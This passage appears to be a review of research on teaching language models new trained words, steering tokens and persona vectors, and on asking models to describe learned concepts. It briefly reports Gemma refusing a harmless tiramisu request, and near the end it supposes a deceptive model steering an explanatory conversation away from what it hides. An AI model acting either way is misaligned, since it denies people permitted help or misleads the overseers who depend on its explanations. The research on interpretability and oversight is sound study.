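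The comparison was with few-shot prompting, which here meant putting five examples of the desired combination in the prompt. The score is the harmonic mean of the success rates for the concepts in the request.

| Request | Few-shot prompt | New words |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
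| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The new words do better only when the request includes "likely", and examples in the prompt work better for "short" alone. The scores for combinations also overstate how often either method meets every condition, because they average the success rates for the separate conditions. With the new words, only 39% of the answers to the triple request were short, so at most 39% can have met all three conditions. With examples in the prompt, the maximum is 24%. The training data also included examples of every combination, so none of them was new to the model.

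The word for "likely" answers may work partly by making answers shorter. When Hewitt and colleagues used only the word for short answers, 72% of the answers were also likely, compared with 67% when they used the word for likely ones. But adding the "likely" word to a request for numbers raised the share of likely answers from 10% to 24% without making more of them short, so the word seems to carry some meaning beyond length.

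Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, went further by training a token for combining behaviours. They began with 15 behaviours that a program can check, such as answering in French or in 10 to 50 words. For each one, they trained a token until the frozen model responded to it much as it did to the written instruction. They froze these tokens and trained an "and" token on pairs of behaviours, holding back four behaviours for testing. The table gives the share of answers from Qwen3-8B that met every condition, for combinations with at least one held-back behaviour.

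| Method | Two behaviours | Three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 71.8% | 54.0% |
| Tokens side by side | 62.1% | 33.2% |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary "and" | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Tokens joined by the learned "and" | 76.9% | 59.5% |
| Learned "and" plus plain instructions | 76.3% | 62.9% |

The learned "and" was trained only on pairs of behaviours, so its success with three is good evidence that it does more than store particular combinations. But with three behaviours, the tokens alone beat plain instructions on only four of seven models, and on one of those by just 0.1 points. With four behaviours on the larger Qwen3-14B, the tokens alone scored 53.5%, against 64.4% for instructions. Tokens and instructions together beat instructions alone in all these cases.

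The embedding of the learned "and" isn't close to that of any existing word. Its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction, whereas the token for French reaches about 0.5 with the word "French". This distance is weak evidence that the learned "and" has a meaning unfamiliar to people, because Radevski and colleagues expected it from their design. They started the embedding at zero and pushed it away from the behaviour tokens. On a smaller model, starting from the ordinary "and" worked about as well.

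### New words against plain instructions

If people can easily describe a concept, they can ask a model for it without a new word. Park and colleagues compared the two methods by giving Mistral the same instructions they had used to generate the training data. The methods did about equally well on short answers. The new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction closed 94.8%, a difference of less than two words per answer. On child-friendly answers, the instruction did clearly better, closing 85.7% of the gap compared with 69.2% for the new word.

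The new words also outperformed fine-tuning, which closed 60.3% of the gap on child-friendly answers. On short answers, fine-tuning averaged −16.5% because the fine-tuned model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, though the median was 86.9%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look for good fine-tuning settings, so fine-tuning was a weak baseline. The size advantage is more convincing, since a new word required training 4,096 numbers and fine-tuning about 3.4 million.

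Ordinary words had a much larger advantage over new tokens in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which uses new tokens to keep a model from picking up a bad trait during fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, an English label for the trait made a reckless answer 4 to 14 nats more likely, where each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The trained token added 0.6 to 1.6 nats on a Qwen model and nothing on Gemma. These tokens served a different purpose from those of Hewitt and colleagues, so the result may not carry over. On a third model, OLMo, every one-word prompt had a similar effect, even "thing", so an effect on behaviour is not enough to show that a token has the intended meaning.

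A new word can work better than an existing one that the model responds to badly. In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained embeddings from definitions, without examples of the behaviour. They replaced a term with a new token throughout a set of definitions and adjusted the token's embedding so that Llama 3.1 8B could better predict the text. One of the terms was "recasting", a teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's sentence correctly without pointing out the mistake. Given 215 sentences that contained mistakes, the model recast 62% of them when the prompt used the new token, but only 17% when it used the word "recasting". With the existing word, the model openly corrected most of the others.

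Putting all the definitions in the prompt raised the figure to 94%, but the model also "corrected" 90% of the sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 54% with the new token. It asked the follow-up question that the prompt required in 63% of its replies, compared with 98% with the token. Sastre and Rosá did not test a one-sentence description of the technique, which might have done as well as the token.

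The other test was less favourable. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model gave false answers to 28.7% by default. That fell to 21.9% when a prompt told it not to generate hallucinations, using the new token in place of the word "hallucinations", and to 19.1% when the prompt used the ordinary word. Both prompts worked mainly by making the model decline more questions. Among the questions it did answer, the share of correct answers did not improve.

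Another alternative to training is to define the new word with examples in the prompt. When Hewitt and colleagues tried this with ten examples, Gemma-3-4B closed an average of 46% of the gap across five concepts, far less than with trained embeddings. The much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96%, but that average includes an overshoot to 140% on the use of "like" and only 41% on wrong answers. Capable models can therefore learn some new words from the prompt alone, which makes training less necessary for them.

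It is less clear whether training an embedding can give a model a concept it does not have at all. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo. With the first token, the model answered factual questions accurately. With the second, it wrote about a famous tower in Montevideo but made up names, dates and heights. Earlier work had trained single embeddings from which a frozen model could reproduce long texts word for word, so limited room in the embedding does not fully explain these errors. Sastre and Rosá conclude that their tokens mainly activate what the model already represents. If this holds generally, neologism learning is best suited to concepts a model has but does not reliably apply when asked, and least suited to those in H − M.

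## Learning from a model what a new word means

The earlier experiments mostly taught models concepts that people already had. The position paper also includes one test of the reverse, where a new word stands for something in the model that people want to learn. Hewitt and colleagues suggest collecting pairs of outputs whose difference people do not yet understand, training a word on that difference, and using the word in prompts to find out what it means. They tried this with Gemma 2B's own concept of a good answer.

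For each of 50 instructions, Gemma wrote seven answers and rated each from 1 to 5, giving its reasons first. The highest-rated answer became the chosen response and the lowest-rated the rejected one. Hewitt and colleagues dropped any instruction whose seven ratings were all equal and trained a new word, "good_m", on the rest. They then asked for answers that were "extremely good_m" or "extremely not good_m", phrases not included in the training. Gemma rated 50 answers of each kind, and the averages were 3.8 and 3.2, respectively. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good_m, Gemma refused, saying that it could not provide unsafe recipes. Refusals were often the answers it rated lowest.

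The gap is modest, though Gemma gives almost everything a 4, which leaves little room for a larger one. The scoring is also circular, because Gemma both defined the concept and graded the test. That is reasonable for checking whether the word captured Gemma's ratings, since the concept is supposed to be Gemma's. But Hewitt and colleagues report no comparison with the ordinary word "good", which might have separated the answers just as well. Refusals alone could also account for much of the difference.

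Probably no one learned a new concept from this. Hewitt and colleagues call the extremely good_m recipe effusive and rich in language, but the part they print is a heading and a list of ingredients. Their most informative finding is that Gemma gives low ratings to answers that refuse a question or dispute its premise, even when they are right to do so. The researchers could see this in the ratings without any new word, and it is easy to describe in English. A proper test would ask people to predict which of two answers Gemma will prefer, before and after working with the word.

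### Asking the model directly

In the follow-up paper, Hewitt and colleagues take a more direct approach: they ask the model what its new word means, and call the reply a self-verbalization. They were surprised that this worked at all, because the training never included a description of the word. They relate it to earlier findings that models trained to make risky bets also become more likely to describe their own behaviour as "risky".

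The simplest way to learn from a model what a new word means is to ask it for a list of synonyms. A longer method uses twelve questions, which make four requests in three wordings each. The model, Gemma, has to give synonyms, describe the answers that the word calls for and the tone it will use, and write an instruction that would produce the same behaviour. The researchers write the first few words of each reply so that Gemma continues with a description. Gemma also answers almost the same questions without the new word. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reads both sets of replies and condenses them into one instruction.

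Hewitt and colleagues point out that a model's description of a new word may be irrelevant or made up. They therefore introduced plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in a prompt with its description and checks whether the model behaves the same way.

### "Lack" as a word for brevity

Plug-in evaluation produced its oddest result in an early experiment with a word for single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for ten synonyms, Gemma's response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "no", "lack" and "absence" in the list. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the work, Hewitt recalls that the team had hoped for something like "short" or "concise" and took "lack" for a negative result. But when they prompted Gemma for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", it wrote little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers.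 Repeat."

Across the test questions, asking for a lack answer reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so the share of the gap closed was

$$\frac{42.9-15.8}{42.9-1.2}\approx 65\%$$

Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, an ordinary word that has the same effect on a model as the new word, though people see no relation between the two. "Lack" also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median length of 37 sentences to 4, so the effect does not depend on the trained token or on Gemma alone. But the two models are not independent, since Google based Gemma on Gemini's technology.

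The "machine-only" part is untested. Nobody asked people what they would expect from a "lack" answer, and some might well guess that it leaves a lot out. Gemma's other synonyms for the concept also make the result look less mysterious. The most effective was "statement", which closed 86% of the gap, and a statement is easily understood as something short. "Text" has nothing to do with brevity but closed 60%, while "record" closed none. Some odd requests may shorten Gemma's answers whatever the new word means.

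Hewitt argues in the blog post that "lack" describes the learned word better than "single-sentence" does, because a plain request for one sentence does not produce the same terse tone. Hewitt judged the tone by reading the answers and did not measure it. An ordinary description did far better than "lack" on length.

### How well the descriptions work

The systematic tests covered the seven simple concepts from the earlier experiments. The table shows how much of the gap each method closed.

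| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions matched or beat the new word on four of the seven concepts. Scores above 100% inflate the descriptions' average a little. If scores were capped at 100%, the averages would be about 90% for the new words and 78% for the descriptions.

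The 127% for wrong answers shows that plug-in evaluation can give a high score to a description that misses the concept. The training examples followed an instruction to give factually wrong or fatally flawed answers. Gemini's summary is instead an instruction to reply with a randomly selected word or a random string of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. Such replies fail in a different way from fluent falsehoods, but a judge would certainly count them as wrong, and they scored about 9.3 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for the training examples.

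The clearest failure is the word for frequent use of "like". Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The summary is an instruction to use a solitary, introspective and slightly awkward tone, and it mentions fillers such as "like" only after that. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini picked up the fillers from the replies, which were full of "like", and not from anything Gemma wrote about the word. If so, part of the 32% comes from one model observing another's behaviour, which a person could have done by reading the answers.

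The synonyms seem to come partly from where the embedding started, and not only from what it learned in training. This word's embedding began as a copy of the one for "single", and "solitary" and "lone" are synonyms of "single". The flattery word also started from "single", and its list includes "unique" and "individual". The word for short answers started from "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "identical", "corresponding" and "accurate" itself. Training the same concept from several different starting words would show how much of each list depends on the starting word.

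Park and colleagues offer some evidence that the echo does not fully explain the synonyms a model gives. They started both of their words from "general", yet Mistral gave "childlike", "uncomplicated" and "simple" for the child-friendly word and "brief", "fleeting" and "succinct" for the short-answer one. They did not test these synonyms in prompts.

The results fit poorly with the claim that existing words fall short, because a paragraph of ordinary English, assembled from the model's own replies, had most of the new word's effect. The paragraph's length supports the argument that new words are briefer, but this argument is weaker than it looks. Gemini's description of the short-answer word runs to more than 100 words, while the instruction used for the training examples was "Be as concise as possible."

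These concepts are also a poor test of the claim, because people chose them and could already describe each one in a short instruction. A harder test would use a concept nobody had described, such as a difference between two models' answers that researchers could measure but not explain.

### An "evil" vector and a word for dread

A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct came closer to such a test, because its training text came from an intervention in the model. The experimenters started with steering vectors and wanted to know whether the model would describe a vector the same way as the people who had named it. Steering vectors work on average, but the size of their effect varies, as Braun reports in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

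They followed the method of *Persona vectors*, which takes a trait and its description and finds a pattern of activity that controls the trait. For "evil", they prompted Qwen to answer the same questions in an evil way and in a normal way, then subtracted the average activations for the normal answers from those for the evil ones. When they added the resulting vector while Qwen wrote its answers, a judge model rated the answers 92.89 out of 100 for evil.

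The experimenters then trained two new words. They trained the first on answers that Qwen had written when prompted to be evil, and the model described this word roughly as expected. They trained the second on answers that Qwen had written with the vector applied. They then questioned the model about the second word and had a judge summarize the replies, which mostly expressed existential dread, with only a hint of evil. Yet answers written with the word scored 80.21 for evil.

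To compare texts with the vector, they ran each text through the unmodified model and measured its projection, or how far the model's activations pointed in the vector's direction. Answers written with the second word had projections more than two standard deviations higher than the steered answers did. The experimenters also asked for answers that were "dreadful but not evil". These projected about as strongly as the steered answers but scored only 18.71 for evil, so a high projection on the "evil" vector does not mean that a text contains much evil.

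The results for the other two traits were similar but less dramatic. The model described the word for sycophancy mainly as warmth. Answers that were "warm but not sycophantic" again had high projections, but scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for the steered answers. The model described the word for hallucination as mysticism. Asking for mystical answers without hallucination did not lower the hallucination score much, perhaps because the judge was too strict. It penalized answers that corrected a falsehood and then played along with it for fun.

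The experimenters concluded that the "evil" vector is better understood as a dread vector that brings evil with it. But in their own control, answers that were "evil but not dreadful" projected onto the vector only slightly less strongly than answers that were dreadful but not evil, which suggests the weaker conclusion that the vector responds to both. One reader of the study thought the original "evil" text sounded like someone melodramatically playing a villain, in which case dread may have been in the data from the start. Another took the results mainly as evidence that steering vectors carry a lot of unintended meaning and that it is hard to train new words that a model will describe faithfully. This reader also pointed out that one can learn little about the rest of the activations from a projection onto one direction.

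Other research also suggests that one label can cover different vectors. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares "evil" vectors extracted in several ways, and the kind of evil they produce depends partly on the method. In Apertus-8B, vectors extracted from dialogue produced more sadism and more aggression from wounded pride.

The experiment supports the position paper's warning about familiar labels, although the experimenters misread the paper on one point. They thought it exempted probing and steering from scrutiny because these methods deal with concepts that people and models share. Hewitt and colleagues do write that such methods can help communicate concepts in the overlap, M ∩ H, but they also expect concepts that seem to belong there to differ on closer inspection. A vector for "evil" that responds to dread is an example. The experiment does not show that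 existing words are inadequate, because the ordinary English words "dread", "warmth" and "mysticism" were enough to correct the labels.

### Whether a description is faithful

A description can reproduce a behaviour without matching what the model represents. Telling a model to write as if each word cost a dollar would probably shorten its answers, but this would not show that the short-answer word means anything about money. Plug-in evaluation measures only the output, so it cannot show whether a description also matches what the model represents. In the "lack" experiment, Gemma's synonym worked even though Gemma made up its explanation that the word was Ancient Greek.

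Natural Language Autoencoders have to pass a somewhat stricter test, because another model must be able to reconstruct the activation from their explanations. The Qwen experiment also measures activations as well as output, but only by projecting them onto one direction. Neither check shows how the model uses the concept.

What a reader can learn from a vector also depends on the method used to turn it into text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) puts the same vectors through several such methods, and a judge model then tries to identify the concept from the text. For a vector about plant viruses, the judge identified the concept from only one method's text. From the others, it chose "scientific research and medical conditions". For a vector about structured lists, all 64 texts from one method were lists, but the items were political,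 and the judge based its answer on the items and missed the list format.

Hewitt concedes in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* that nobody has yet characterized when self-verbalization works. The post suggests that it may be less likely for concepts that are less closely tied to particular words. This would be a serious limit, since people would most need the model's help with those concepts.

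Self-verbalization can also produce words that do not exist. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe child-friendly answers using their trained word, it sometimes produced "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily", and explained the second as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone." Their main hypothesis is that Mistral was trying to produce the trained word and failed because that word had never appeared in the answers it was trained on. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they had not blocked the model from producing it. They also consider whether Mistral was combining meaningful parts of words, as it might if it were coining a word for its own concept.

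The explanation is plausible, since the training changed only how the model reads the word and gave the model no practice in writing it. The Qwen experimenters had a related problem, because the model often treated their new word as a typing mistake unless they supplied the beginning of the reply. Putting "poornessily" into prompts for a fresh copy of Mistral would show whether the word has any effect of its own, but Park and colleagues leave the invented words to future work.

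### Learning through conversation

A person who asks a model a single question has to interpret the answer without the model's help. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agentic interpretability", in which the model acts as a teacher. Over a conversation of many turns, the model infers what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user understand it better. The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which examine a model's internal parts.

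Their main example is again from chess. They imagine a version of AlphaZero built on a language model that questions a player and finds that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new word, "super_chess_37", for a concept just beyond the player's reach, sets puzzles on that concept and answers the player's questions. The grandmasters in the real chess study could not ask questions. Such a conversation would let players do so, but it is so far hypothetical, as are the paper's other examples.

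These conversations would also be hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the explanation. No two conversations are alike, so researchers cannot easily repeat one or change a single factor in it. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for users to some extent, while still measuring whether the conversations help people with a real task, such as finding faults in a model faster. In the chess example, researchers could test people on new puzzles before and after the lessons, provided that a control group spent the same time discussing something else.

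Kim and colleagues accept that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A deceptive one could steer the conversation away from what it was hiding, so they consider inspective methods better suited to high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two, with researchers altering a model's internals while it explains what is happening, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A model that lied would then have to keep its explanation consistent with what the researchers could see. The same check would be useful with honest models, because they can mislead people unintentionally, as Gemma did with its Ancient Greek.
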